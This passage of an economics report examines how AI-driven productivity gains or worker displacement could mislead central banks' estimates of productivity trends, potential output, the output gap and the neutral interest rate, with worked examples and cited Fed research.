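Suppose the probability of high growth starts at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. Growth averages 3 percent in the high-growth regime and 1.5 percent in the low-growth regime, with typical noise of 1.5 points in both. A year of 3 percent growth is about 1.65 times as likely in the high-growth regime as in the low-growth one. After one such year, the odds become 1.65 to 3, a probability of about 35 percent. A second raises the probability to 48 percent and a third to 60 percent. Full models also allow for the chance that the regime has just changed.

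With the same numbers, the latest yearly growth of 2.1 percent would lower the probability only from 25 to about 23 percent, because it lies close to the midpoint between 1.5 and 3 percent.

The economists James Kahn and Robert Rich developed a well-known model of this kind. In the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), they and Alexander Cline estimated a 41 percent probability that the United States was in a high-growth regime. Musalem reported that staff at the St. Louis Fed, using the same approach, put the probability at 25 percent for the first quarter of 2026. The two estimates come from different teams and data, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the evidence for a boom got weaker. Kahn and Rich's model has a decent record. It detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years.

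The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, published in May 2026, used a similar model and didn't find strong evidence of a shift either. It describes its probabilities as statistical assessments that can change with new data. Both 2026 estimates came out before the stronger growth of the second and third quarters.

Kahn and Rich's original model uses consumption and workers' pay as well as productivity, because in standard growth theory all three eventually grow together. This helps to separate a lasting productivity gain from a temporary one. But if AI moves income from workers to owners, pay could lag behind productivity for a long time. The model might then miss a real acceleration and give a central bank a low probability of high growth during a boom that was also displacing workers.

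### Why the US readings disagree

The Chicago Fed reports that labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.5 percent a year since 2023, compared with 1.1 percent from 2011 to 2019. But the St. Louis Fed estimates that since the release of ChatGPT, total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms use workers and equipment, has grown slightly more slowly than its historical average.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Compared with |
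|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 1.1% in 2011–19 |
| Output per hour | End of 2019 to 2026 Q3 | 2.2% | 1.5% from end of 2007 to end of 2019 |
| Output per hour | 2025 Q3 to 2026 Q3 | 2.1% | 2.1% since 1947 |
| Adjusted TFP | End of 2022 to end of 2025 | 1.11% | 1.23% historical average |

Much of the disagreement about output per hour comes from the choice of dates. Productivity growth spiked to nearly 7 percent during the pandemic, then dropped to about −2 percent in early 2022. An average that begins in 2023 may include some recovery from that drop, while one that begins at the end of 2019 includes the whole swing. Compared with the unusually weak years from 2011 to 2019, productivity growth is 1.4 points higher if the average begins in 2023 and 0.7 points higher if it begins at the end of 2019. Growth in the latest year only matches the average since 1947.

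The gap between growth in output per hour and growth in adjusted TFP comes from equipment, skills and heavier use of both. If the figures are right, these factors account for more than half of the 2.5 percent growth in output per hour since 2023, though the figures don't cover exactly the same periods.

The readings are compatible. American workers are producing more per hour than they would have on the pre-pandemic trend, but there is little sign yet that faster technological progress is the reason. A central bank can count the new equipment as extra capacity now, but it has much less reason to assume that productivity will keep growing this fast once investment slows.

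### When weak demand makes productivity look better

Average productivity can rise without anyone becoming more productive. Suppose an office has two clerks who each work 50 hours. One processes 12 claims an hour and the other eight, so together they process 1,000 claims in 100 hours. Demand then falls by a fifth, and the manager cuts the slower clerk to 25 hours. The office now processes 800 claims in 75 hours, so output per hour has risen by almost 7 percent, even though each clerk works at the same speed. Economists call this a *composition effect*.

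The same thing can happen across industries. If restaurants close and software companies don't, average output per hour goes up. During the lockdowns in the second quarter of 2020, US productivity rose at an annual rate of 10.6 percent, according to investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020). Many low-wage workers were on furlough, which changed the composition of the workforce. But productivity rose again in the next quarter, at a rate of 4.9 percent, when many of them came back, so composition can't have been the only cause of these increases.

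Both a demand shortfall and displacement can easily produce composition effects. In an ordinary recession, firms often keep underused staff at first, which lowers output per hour. When they later lay people off, output per hour can jump while the economy is still weak. A central bank that attributed the jump to better technology would mistake a weak economy for a boom.

Mass layoffs don't fit the current US figures well, because total hours worked rose slightly over the year to mid-2026. A slower change could still matter, because if firms stop hiring beginners, the average worker becomes more experienced even though total hours hardly move. Growth accounting removes some of this effect by adjusting for skills, but it can't detect when a firm keeps the better of two equally qualified clerks.

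AI investment can change the mix too. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from a fund manager, argues that spending on AI equipment adds a lot to GDP and needs few workers, so measured productivity rises even if AI isn't helping most people do their jobs. This is plausible, but GDP excludes imports, so a chip bought from abroad adds to investment without adding to US output. The effect should come mainly from what American firms and builders produce. It also requires strong investment demand, so it could occur during a demand shortfall only if consumption was weak while investment stayed strong.

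### Work that the statistics miss

Before firms benefit from a new technology, they have to train staff, write software and change how they operate. Musalem notes that much of this work is hard to measure. Measured productivity can therefore be too low at first and too high later, a pattern economists call the *productivity J-curve*.

Suppose an office usually processes 1,000 claims in 100 hours. One year its clerks spend ten of those hours redesigning their work around AI. They process only 900 claims, so measured output per hour falls from ten to nine. The redesign is also valuable output, but the statistics don't count it. Two years later the redesign is finished and the clerks process 1,150 claims in 100 hours. Measured productivity has risen 28 percent from its low point, but the office is only 15 percent more productive than it was before the redesign.

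A demand shortfall can look like the first half of the curve. If insurers send too few claims and the manager keeps all the clerks, they also process nine an hour. The manager can see whether the clerks are redesigning their work or waiting for claims, but national statistics on output and hours don't record this. However, there is no reason to expect a shortfall to produce the second half of the curve, where the office handles more claims than ever.

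US productivity isn't in an obvious dip. Hidden AI investment might still be holding down measured growth, in which case true growth is even faster than 2.5 percent. Alternatively, gains from earlier automation might be arriving now and making growth look faster than it is. Both could be happening at once, and the usual statistics don't show how much each contributes.

### When faster work doesn't become more output

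Many studies have found that AI speeds up individual tasks. In the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* (2026), Daly said that most studies of the whole economy had so far found limited evidence of an effect. She also cited a survey published in February 2026, in which more than 5,000 executives reported little impact on productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI has improved a great deal since then, but there are reasons why faster work might not raise total output much.

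One is that other steps in a process limit the gains from AI. Daly's example was a bank that uses AI to check documents in a loan application. The bank saves time and money, but the process as a whole stays the same. She compared it to a factory that replaces its steam engine with an electric motor and leaves the factory floor unchanged.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a large gap of this kind in software. According to an article published by MIT Sloan in September 2026, their study showed that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match. The gap between coding and releases suggests a bottleneck in production, such as testing or review, which a demand shortfall doesn't explain. A shortfall could explain the lag in downloads, which suggests a lack of customers, at least for those products.

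Another reason is that people also want things AI can't make cheaply. Suppose a town divides 100 hours of work equally between software and care for the elderly, and people always want the two in the same proportion. AI then doubles output per hour in software. To keep that proportion, workers move until 33 hours go to software and 67 to care. The town gets a third more of both. If AI doubles software productivity again, 20 hours go to software and the town gets just 20 percent more of both.

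The economist William Baumol described this effect in 1967, and Musalem cites it as a reason why very large gains in one industry may do little for the whole economy. The effect doesn't require weak demand, because everyone in the town still has a job. But they all keep working only if software workers can do care work and households spend enough to employ them there. If either condition fails, hours fall, and output per hour may look better than it would if the workers had moved.

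## Estimate potential output and the output gap

To calculate potential output, a central bank has to estimate how many hours people could work and how much equipment they would have, as well as the productivity trend. Economists have several ways to estimate potential output, but most rely on recent output. Economists who use these methods therefore tend to recognize a productivity boom late, and they can mistake a long demand shortfall for a loss of capacity.

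### Adding up hours, equipment and technology

The *production function* method estimates a normal level for each ingredient of output and then combines them. In growth rates:

potential growth = labour's share of income × growth in potential hours + capital's share × growth in equipment + trend TFP growth

Suppose potential hours grow by 0.5 percent a year, equipment by 2.5 percent and TFP by 0.7 percent, and workers receive 60 percent of income. Potential output then grows by 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.7 = 2 percent a year.

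The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which forecasts the economy for the US Congress, applies this method to businesses outside farming and simpler ones to the rest of the economy. According to *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate, 2018), CBO estimates a trend for each ingredient over the current and previous business cycles. CBO removes temporary ups and downs based on how each ingredient usually moves with unemployment.

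AI could lead staff to misjudge every component of potential output. If it raises TFP growth from 0.7 to 1.7 percent, potential output grows by 3 percent a year, but average TFP growth over two business cycles will mostly reflect the slower earlier years. If displaced workers give up looking for jobs, unemployment hardly rises, so staff may conclude that potential hours have fallen even though more spending would bring those people back. A new data centre also counts as extra capacity even if it has too few customers.

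### How the error grows

Suppose output starts at potential and grows by 2.5 percent a year. Staff assume that potential output grows by 2 percent a year, but it really grows by 3 percent. The table shows the estimated and true output gaps, and how far the Taylor rule's interest rate is from the one it would give with the right inputs.

| After | Estimated gap | True gap | Error in the policy rate from the gap alone | Error if staff also miss a 1-point rise in r* |
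|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +0.5% | −0.5% | 0.5 points too high | 0.5 points too low |
| 2 years | +1% | −1% | 1 point too high | none |
| 4 years | +2% | −2% | 2 points too high | 1 point too high |

After two years, staff think the economy is overheating, so the rule raises the rate by half a point. If they used the true output gap, the rule would lower the rate by half a point.

The last column shows what happens if staff who miss the boom also miss the rise in r* that it causes. The two errors cancel only briefly, after two years, because the error in r* stays the same while the error in the gap grows every year.

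### Letting a filter draw the trend

A *statistical filter* needs only a record of real output. It treats the slow movements as potential and everything else as the gap. The best-known one, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, chooses the trend that makes this total as small as possible:

sum of (output − trend)² + penalty × sum of (change in the trend's growth)²

If the penalty were zero, the trend would follow output exactly and the output gap would always be zero, while a very large penalty would make the trend almost a straight line.

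The filter can't distinguish between causes of growth. If AI raised capacity and output quickly, much of the increase would at first look like a temporary boom. If displaced workers spent less for many years, the trend would gradually bend down towards the weaker output, and the estimated gap would close even if none of those workers had found new jobs.

Filters are least reliable for the most recent quarters, which are the ones a central bank cares about. Suppose output, after allowing for normal growth, is 100 for two years and then 103. A simple filter sets the trend for each year to the average of that year, the two years before it and the two years after it. The two years after the latest one haven't happened yet, so the filter averages 100, 100 and 103, which puts the trend at 101 and output 2 above it.

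If output then rises to 106 and 109, the trend for the third year, when output was 103, becomes 103.6, so output was 0.6 below trend. If output instead falls to 100 in both years, the trend becomes 100.6, so output was 2.4 above it. Even with perfect data for the first three years, staff couldn't have known which path output would take.

### Working backwards from inflation

Inflation tends to rise when output is above potential, so economists also try to infer the gap from it. They use a *Phillips curve*, which in a simple form is:

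change in inflation = slope × output gap + other influences

If the slope is 0.2 and inflation falls by 0.4 percentage points when nothing else affects inflation, the gap must be −2 percent. This method needs data on inflation as well as output, and an estimate of the slope.

An AI productivity gain is one of the "other influences". If cheaper software accounts for half of the fall in inflation, the gap is −1 percent, and if it accounts for all of it, there is no slack. The central bank has to know how much AI has lowered inflation before it can use inflation to measure slack. It also has to know whether the slope has changed, because the evidence from American cities with many robots suggests that automation may flatten it. With a slope of 0.1 and no contribution from cheaper software, the same fall in inflation would mean a gap of −4 percent.

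In the United States in 2026, a model could easily make the opposite mistake and show the economy overheating even if many office workers were short of work. This could happen if the model left out two sources of higher prices. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) forecast that tariffs would keep inflation high this year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that prices had risen for things data centres need, such as memory chips.

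The Fed's staff estimate potential output by combining several methods using their own judgment. One model they consider estimates a common cycle from nine statistics, including output, unemployment, hours and inflation. More data can help, but the model's estimates may still be wrong if AI changes how these statistics normally move together.

### How wrong were the estimates?

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested eight methods on the US output figures available in each quarter from 1966 to 1997. They compared each estimate with one for the same quarter that used all the data up to 2000. The table shows five of the methods. The Kuttner model adds inflation to the Watson model, and the Gerlach–Smets model adds it to the Harvey–Clark model.

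| Method | Uses inflation | Typical revision (percentage points) | Quarters with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodrick–Prescott filter | No | 1.8 | 41% |
| Watson | No | 2.8 | 42% |
| Kuttner | Yes | 4.0 | 49% |
| Harvey–Clark | No | 1.8 | 34% |
| Gerlach–Smets | Yes | 2.2 | 41% |

These revisions are about as large as the gaps themselves. For the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the typical final gap was 1.7 percent in either direction.

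To find what caused the revisions, Orphanides and van Norden reran each method on the revised output figures, still using only data up to the quarter being estimated. For the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the typical revision fell only from 1.8 to 1.6 points. Most of the error came from not knowing later output, so more accurate early figures would have helped only a little.

Adding inflation made the estimates worse in both pairs. Inflation may contain useful information, but the larger models have more parameters to estimate, and those estimates changed as new data arrived. Orphanides and van Norden later found in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* that many gap estimates seem to predict inflation well in hindsight but do much worse in real time.

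Of the eight methods, a straight trend line with a bend at the end of 1973 gave the wrong sign least often, 22 percent of the time. But Orphanides and van Norden chose the date of the bend themselves and assumed that economists would have recognised it by 1977. In 2026, nobody has a reliable date for an AI boom to use in this method.

Like these simple models, professional judgment has produced estimates that later needed large revisions. The Fed staff's estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s were typically revised by 2.8 points. The errors also tend to last. Money and Banking found that from 2002 to 2014, every early estimate showed a weaker economy than current estimates do, by an average of 1.5 points. During the inflation surge that began in 2021, early estimates showed slack, while current ones put output above potential.

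### When weak demand looks like lost capacity

These comparisons rely on the later estimate being more accurate, which it may not be. Economists may have revised potential output down only because actual output stayed low.

Coibion and colleagues tested this using shocks that other economists had identified. Some, such as unexpected changes in interest rates or government spending, affect output only temporarily, so estimates of potential output should hardly change. Others, such as improvements in technology, have lasting effects, so the estimates should reflect them quickly.

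They found nearly the reverse. After an unexpected rise in interest rates, output fell for a while, and then the Fed staff's estimate of potential output fell and stayed down. The estimate rose after an increase in government spending. But when technology improved, output rose at once, while the estimate took about two years to catch up.

Tax changes produced a similar delay, even though Fed staff would have known about any major tax law. This suggests a lack of information wasn't the only problem. Coibion and colleagues reproduced almost all of these responses with a Hodrick–Prescott filter, so the more elaborate official methods seem to behave much like an average of recent output growth.

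The samples are short, and one result, for oil prices, changed when the economists used a different statistical method. But the overall pattern also appeared in CBO's estimates and in International Monetary Fund (IMF) and OECD estimates for other countries, many of them European. Ramey (2018), who reviewed the paper, found the evidence convincing.

This matters for AI because displacement could weaken demand for years. Suppose lower spending by displaced workers keeps output 4 percent below potential, and each year staff lower their estimate of potential by a fifth of the gap they see. Their estimate of the gap shrinks to 3.2 percent after one year and 1.3 percent after five. By then, the Taylor rule gives a policy rate about 1.3 percentage points too high, although the displaced workers could still do the work and no capacity has been lost.

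Something like this may have happened after the 2008 financial crisis. By 2017, official estimates showed that the US output gap had closed, mostly because economists had lowered their estimates of potential output. Coibion and colleagues used other methods and concluded that the gap had widened by 5 to 10 percentage points since early 2007. If they are right, the early post-2008 estimates that Money and Banking counts as too pessimistic may have been more accurate than today's.

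Weak demand can also reduce capacity, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model, where it leads firms to invest less. Economists call such lasting damage *hysteresis*. Coibion and colleagues call the evidence for it scant, but if hysteresis does occur, lower estimates of potential output will be correct. A central bank would still be wrong to conclude that demand had never been the problem, because earlier rate cuts could have prevented some of the damage.

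### Methods that separate the shocks

Coibion and colleagues got better results with a method that Olivier Blanchard and Danny Quah published in 1989. It uses a VAR of output growth and unemployment and assumes that demand shocks can't change output permanently, which resembles Galí's assumption about productivity. Potential output is then the part of output that comes from shocks with permanent effects.

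When calculated with only the data available at the time, this estimate of potential output reacted strongly to changes in technology, taxes and oil supply, but not significantly to changes in interest rates or government spending. Its real-time record is much better than that of the official estimates, at least for temporary demand shocks.

This method could still fail in the AI case. If income moves permanently from workers to owners, and interest rates don't fall enough to make up for the lost spending, demand may stay weak for good. The method would then classify the fall in output as a supply shock, because it assumes that only supply shocks can have permanent effects on output.

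Another approach uses a full model of the economy, such as the New York Fed model that Williams used, to calculate what output would be if prices and wages adjusted immediately. An economist can build displacement into such a model. But the estimate depends heavily on whether the model is right, and Coibion and colleagues noted in 2018 that these models were too new to have a real-time record. Potential output also means something slightly different in these models, because a temporary rise in government spending can change it.

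### The official US numbers

The Fed publishes its staff's estimates of potential output with a delay of about five years, so CBO's are a more useful guide to current official thinking. In February 2026, CBO projected that potential output would grow an average of 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036.

AI accounts for very little of this. CBO assumed that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the period, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Third Way, another think tank, notes that CBO's previous outlook hadn't highlighted generative AI. CBO expects the effects to be gradual because such technologies "typically take years to integrate into business processes," as quoted by Quartz.

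The Trump administration expected the economy to grow by 3.0 percent a year, according to AEI, while CBO forecast 1.8 percent. These are forecasts of actual output, and AI isn't the only reason they differ, but over a decade they would imply very different levels of capacity. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost from AI than CBO does, though he doubted anybody could know the real number.

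CBO's assumption fits the evidence so far. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on total productivity still appeared small, and that the recent pickup probably had older causes. But CBO finished its economic forecast in early December 2025, before a year of rapid progress in AI.

If AI adds a percentage point to annual growth, roughly the forecast in the surveys Goolsbee cited, CBO's path for potential output would be about 1.8 percent too low after two years. A central bank that used that path in the Taylor rule would set its rate 0.9 points too high, not counting any change in the neutral rate. If AI adds nothing, the path would be only 0.2 percent too high, and the policy rate would be 0.1 points too low.

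## Estimate the neutral interest rate

The Taylor rule's policy rate moves one for one with the neutral rate, r*, so a 1-point error in r* shifts that rate as much as a 2-point error in the output gap. Six US measures of r* for the last quarter of 2025 ranged from a little under 1 percent to a little over 3 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026). An AI boom or a demand shortfall would also affect each measure differently, and some would hardly move for years.

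### How the best-known model works

Kathryn Holston, Thomas Laubach and John Williams built the best-known model of r*. The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* publishes its estimates for the United States, Canada and the euro area. The model infers r* from real GDP, inflation and the policy rate. In simplified form, its main equations are:

output gap = persistence × recent gaps − sensitivity × (recent real rates − r*) + temporary demand shock

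inflation = recent inflation + slope × last quarter's output gap + temporary price shock

r* = coefficient × trend growth + catch-all

The last equation is the Ramsey rule, but it replaces impatience with a term for everything else that affects saving and investment, such as ageing, inequality and public debt.

Suppose output starts at potential, which staff think grows by 2 percent a year. They estimate r* at 1 percent, and the real policy rate is 2 percent. If each percentage point that the real rate is above r* lowers output by half a percent, output should grow by only 1.5 percent this year and end up 0.5 percent below potential, but it grows by 2 percent.

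Potential output may have grown by 2.5 percent, in which case the gap is −0.5 percent after all. Or r* may be 2 percent, which would mean the interest rate wasn't holding spending back and the gap is zero. Inflation should help distinguish these cases, but with a slope of 0.2 it would fall by only 0.1 percentage points in the first and stay the same in the second. A change in petrol prices could easily hide the difference. Even if inflation stays the same, r* may still be 1 percent, because something temporary, such as a tax rebate, may have raised spending this year.

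With so little information, the error bands around such estimates often span several percentage points. The model uses a Kalman filter, so its estimates of trend growth and the catch-all term adjust only partly to each surprise. The 2023 version also lets the size of temporary shocks vary and allows for a persistent supply shock during the pandemic.

### What AI would do to the estimate

A productivity boom raises the estimate of r* through trend growth. With the yearly gain of 0.1 from the earlier example and a coefficient of 1 on trend growth, a boom that adds 1 percentage point to growth raises the estimate by 0.1 points after one year and 0.4 points after five.

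Lower inflation could even push the estimate of r* the wrong way. The model has no term for AI's effect on inflation, so if AI lowers inflation, the model may estimate a negative output gap to fit some of the fall. A lower catch-all term can account for that gap, because it reduces the estimate of r* and so implies that the interest rate was holding back spending more than staff thought. The estimate could therefore stay flat in a boom that had raised the true rate.

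A demand shortfall lowers the catch-all, also slowly. In the earlier worked example, displacement left demand 4.3 short of capacity and r* fell by about 2.2 points. If the gain on the catch-all were also 0.1, the estimate of r* would fall by 0.2 points after one year and 0.9 after five.

The Holston–Laubach–Williams model has been slow to respond to weak demand before. *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (Cúrdia, 2026) compares it with a measure that also responds to some temporary changes. In the first year of the 2008 financial crisis, that measure fell by nearly 5 percentage points, while the model's estimate declined modestly. In the pandemic, the measure fell by nearly 4 points, while the model's estimate hardly moved. That may be appropriate for a long-run measure, since the disruption passed within three years, but a central bank facing a sudden wave of displacement couldn't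 rely on the model for a warning.

If a boom and a shortfall happen together, their effects on r* can cancel out. For example, if AI raises the growth term by half a point and lowers the catch-all by half a point, the estimate of r* doesn't change. The New York Fed plots trend growth next to r*, so staff can look at the two parts separately. But the growth term measures growth in output, not productivity, so it won't change if productivity grows half a point faster while the labour force grows half a point more slowly.

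### Other estimates

The model by Thomas Lubik and Christian Matthes makes fewer assumptions. It is a vector autoregression of output growth, inflation and the real interest rate, with weights that can change over time, and it defines r* as the real rate it forecasts five years ahead. It doesn't assume that faster growth raises r*, so a boom would raise the estimate only if the data led the model to forecast higher real rates. A demand shortfall might not lower the estimate much until the central bank had cut rates.

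Cúrdia's measure of the medium-run neutral rate comes from a structural model, which describes how households and firms behave. It averages the model's forecasts of the short-run neutral rate, with most weight on the next five years. Cúrdia tested it by simulating the economy under different policy rules. If the Fed knew the neutral rate exactly, following the short-run rate would keep unemployment 0.2 points closer to its target than following the medium-run rate. With realistic measurement errors, following the medium-run rate did slightly better, and the policy rate fluctuated less. A rule with a constant neutral rate did much worse than either. But the simulated economy came from the same model, so the test can't show how well the measure would work if AI changed the economy in ways the model leaves out.

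Policymakers' own estimates come from the longer-run interest rates they submit each quarter. The median was 3.1 percent in March and June 2026, which gives an r* of 1.1 percent after subtracting the 2 percent inflation target. The median rarely changes, and it was 3.0 percent throughout 2025, according to FRED's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Fed Funds Rate*. The June median doesn't include the new chair, Warsh, who is the best-known advocate of the view that AI justifies lower rates, because he submitted no projections, according to The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026).

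| Measure | US estimate of r* | Date of estimate | Part of the future it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model on Liberty Street Economics | 0.46% | 2024 | Long run |
| Holston–Laubach–Williams | A little under 1% | 2025 Q4 | Long run |
| Policymakers' median | 1.1% | June 2026 | Long run |
| Average of the St. Louis Fed's six measures | 1.43% | 2025 Q4 | Mixed |
| Cúrdia's structural model | About 1.5% | August 2026 | Mostly the next five years |
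| Inflation-protected government bonds | A little over 3% | 2025 Q4 | Years 11 to 20 |

Estimates for other countries are in the lower part of this range. Liberty Street Economics put global r* at 0.31 percent in 2024, broadly in line with an average for the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada. In August 2025 Williams put r* in those four economies at around 0.5 percent, according to investingLive (2025), and warned against relying on precise estimates.

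Economists also disagree about how much r* has risen since the pandemic. MNI's *R-Star Likely Rose Post-Pandemic* reports that the Holston–Laubach–Williams model's real-time estimates, made with the data available at the time, rose by only a quarter of a point between 2019 and 2024. The trend model shows a rise of about 1 point. Part of the difference may come from hindsight, because later data can change a model's estimates for earlier years. Liberty Street Economics therefore recommends comparing real-time estimates only with other real-time estimates.

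AI's effect on the neutral rate may be too small to detect in estimates like these. The American Action Forum quotes a University of Chicago poll in which almost 60 percent of 45 economists expected AI to lower the neutral rate by less than 0.2 percentage points over the next two years. The Kansas City Fed's monthly estimates, introduced in *Introducing New Monthly Estimates of the Natural Rate of Interest* (Glover and Oliyide, 2026), give staff more recent numbers but don't remove this uncertainty.

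### Whether interest rates were high or low

In August 2026 the Fed's policy rate was between 3.50 and 3.75 percent. Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026) noted that this was below neutral by Cúrdia's estimate but about half a point above neutral by policymakers' projections. The two estimates of r* differ by only 0.4 points. Most of the disagreement comes from how one adjusts the policy rate for inflation.

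| Real policy rate compared with neutral | Policymakers' r* (1.1%) | Cúrdia's r* (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract current inflation (3%) | 0.5 points below | 0.9 points below |
| Subtract the inflation target (2%) | 0.5 points above | 0.1 points above |

Borrowers care about the inflation they expect over the life of the loan. If AI is about to bring inflation down to 2 percent, the second row is more accurate and policy was slightly tight. If inflation stays at 3 percent, policy was loose. Two officials who agree on r* can therefore disagree about the interest rate because only one expects an AI boom to lower inflation.

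### Has faster growth gone with higher rates?

The model's growth term assumes that r* rises with growth, so the model can't show that it does. Kurt Lunsford tested the link directly in the Cleveland Fed's *Productivity Growth and Real Interest Rates in the Long Run*, using US data on real short-term interest rates and TFP growth from 1914 to 2016. Lunsford smoothed both series over 10, 15 and 20 years and found correlations between −0.40 and −0.61, meaning that faster productivity growth went with lower real interest rates, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the data from 1948 onwards, the correlations ranged from −0.49 to 0.07, and five of the six were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

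These are actual interest rates, not neutral ones. Productivity grew fast from 1935 to 1954, but the Fed held Treasury bill rates down for part of that time because of the war. From 1980 to 1994 productivity grew slowly and real rates were high, partly because the Fed was fighting inflation. A century also contains only about five separate 20-year periods, so a few unusual episodes can determine the result.

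Lunsford and West (2018), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates*, compared real rates with more than 30 variables, mostly from 1890 to 2016. TFP growth again had a negative correlation with real rates, but growth in total hours worked had a positive one. Real rates also tended to be lower when more of the population was between 40 and 64, when people save a lot. Lunsford and West note that a 2016 paper by James Hamilton and co-authors also found no reliable link between GDP growth and real rates.

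If AI raises productivity while people work fewer hours, these correlations give little reason to expect a higher r*. They don't prove the Ramsey rule wrong, since other forces may have hidden its effect. But Mian and colleagues also found that slower growth explained only a small part of the fall in r* before 2008. A central bank should therefore be more cautious than the theory suggests about raising its estimate of r* one for one with productivity growth.

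Some policymakers rely on the link between productivity and r* anyway. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) said he had modestly raised his long-run estimate of r* in 2025 because of higher productivity. He also expects firms to borrow more to invest in AI and households to save less because they expect higher wages. Both would raise r*, but the extra borrowing requires only that firms keep building, while the fall in saving depends on households expecting higher wages.

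### How the path of productivity affects bond yields

In the Bank of England slides *Panel Discussion on Long-term R*, Cesa-Bianchi (2026) separates the trend in the neutral rate from its temporary ups and downs. A productivity gain can raise the neutral rate for several years without changing the trend, so whether an estimate picks up the gain depends on which years it covers.

The table applies this to real interest rates in the bond market, assuming that investors foresee the boom, the policy rate follows r*, and r* rises one for one with growth.

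| Expected boom | Average real rate, next 10 years | Real rate, years 6–10 | Real rate, years 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point faster growth for 3 years | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point faster growth for 10 years | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 point faster growth permanently | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The bond measure in the St. Louis Fed's comparison covers years 11 to 20, so it would miss a ten-year boom like the one in the Chicago Fed's simulations. Its high reading of just over 3 percent is therefore poor evidence that investors expect such a boom.

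Cesa-Bianchi also describes research on how markets react when the large US technology companies report better profits than investors expected. Share prices, the dollar and the inflation priced into financial markets rise, but long-term real yields stay roughly flat. Cesa-Bianchi reads this as consistent with a temporary rise in productivity growth. It is also consistent with forces that offset each other. Cesa-Bianchi's answer to how AI affects r* is "it depends," and the slides list several ways AI could lower the trend in r*, including fear of job loss and profits going to people who save a lot, and several ways AI could raise it, including more use of capital and public spending on an AI race.

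### What investors did when AI models came out

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, looked at days when investors learned something about AI. They used four models and the daily prices of inflation-protected bonds to estimate the average real short-term rate investors expect five to ten years ahead. By September 2025, the estimates had risen an average of 116 *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point) from their lows in 2020 and 2021.

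The economists then added up the changes in the r* estimates in the three days around each of 26 major AI releases, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. If investors thought AI would raise r*, the estimates should have risen on those days. They fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, depending on the estimation model. The falls were statistically significant in three of the four models, though only weakly in two of those three.

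Investors may have saved more because AI made the future less certain, as people who fear displacement would. They may also have expected AI to hold inflation and interest rates down, or to raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. Christensen and Rudebusch found no support for any of these explanations in other data, such as saving rates. The method also misses what investors learn gradually, such as by reading company reports or watching their own staff use AI, because those effects fall on other days. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI news drove the rise in r*.

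Government borrowing doesn't explain much of the rise either. In the days around 52 events that changed the outlook for US public finances, the estimates rose by an average of 23 basis points, about a fifth of the total. The effect wasn't statistically significant, and it may be overstated because Christensen and Rudebusch chose the events generously. They call the rest of the rise a puzzle.

### When estimates echo the central bank

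In 1931 the Harvard economist John H. Williams wrote that the natural rate was like faith, "seen by its works." By his reasoning, if prices are stable, the central bank must have found it. The St. Louis Fed quotes him to illustrate that nobody can observe r* directly. It also mentions the separate criticism that the central bank's own actions can influence model-based estimates.

Suppose r* is really 2 percent, but the central bank thinks it is 1 percent and holds the real rate there for several years. Spending should become too strong and inflation should rise. If cheap software hides the rise in inflation, the data will show a low interest rate, steady prices and no sign of overheating. A model's estimate of r* will then move towards 1 percent, which appears to confirm the central bank's mistaken view. The Lubik–Matthes model is particularly prone to this error because it forecasts interest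 rates partly from their past values.

Bond investors may be repeating the central bank's view too. Christensen and Rudebusch cite research by Sebastian Hillenbrand, who found that almost all of the fall in long-term US yields from 1989 to 2021 happened in three-day windows around Fed meetings. One explanation is that investors used the meetings to learn what the Fed believed about the long run. In that case, bond yields partly reflected the Fed's own view of r*, and didn't give its staff a fully independent estimate.

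Christensen and Rudebusch found the same pattern in their estimates of r* before 2020, but not since. From their lows in 2020 and 2021, the estimates rose overall but fell by an average of 23 basis points around Fed meetings. Bond yields may therefore be a more independent source than they used to be, though nobody has established what investors were responding to instead.

The Fed's projections aren't independent of the other measures either. The St. Louis Fed finds that the median projection tends to move towards the average of other estimates after a delay, so agreement between the two may only mean that policymakers have caught up.

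### What a rise in long-term real yields can show

A long-term real yield contains more than investors' forecast of the policy rate:

long-term real yield = average expected real policy rate + risk premiums

The premiums are the extra return investors want for tying up their money for years or holding bonds that are harder to sell. If a 10-year real yield rises by 1 percentage point and premiums account for 0.6 points of that, investors expect real policy rates to be 0.4 points higher. A central bank that treated the whole rise as an increase in r* would set its policy rate 0.6 points too high.

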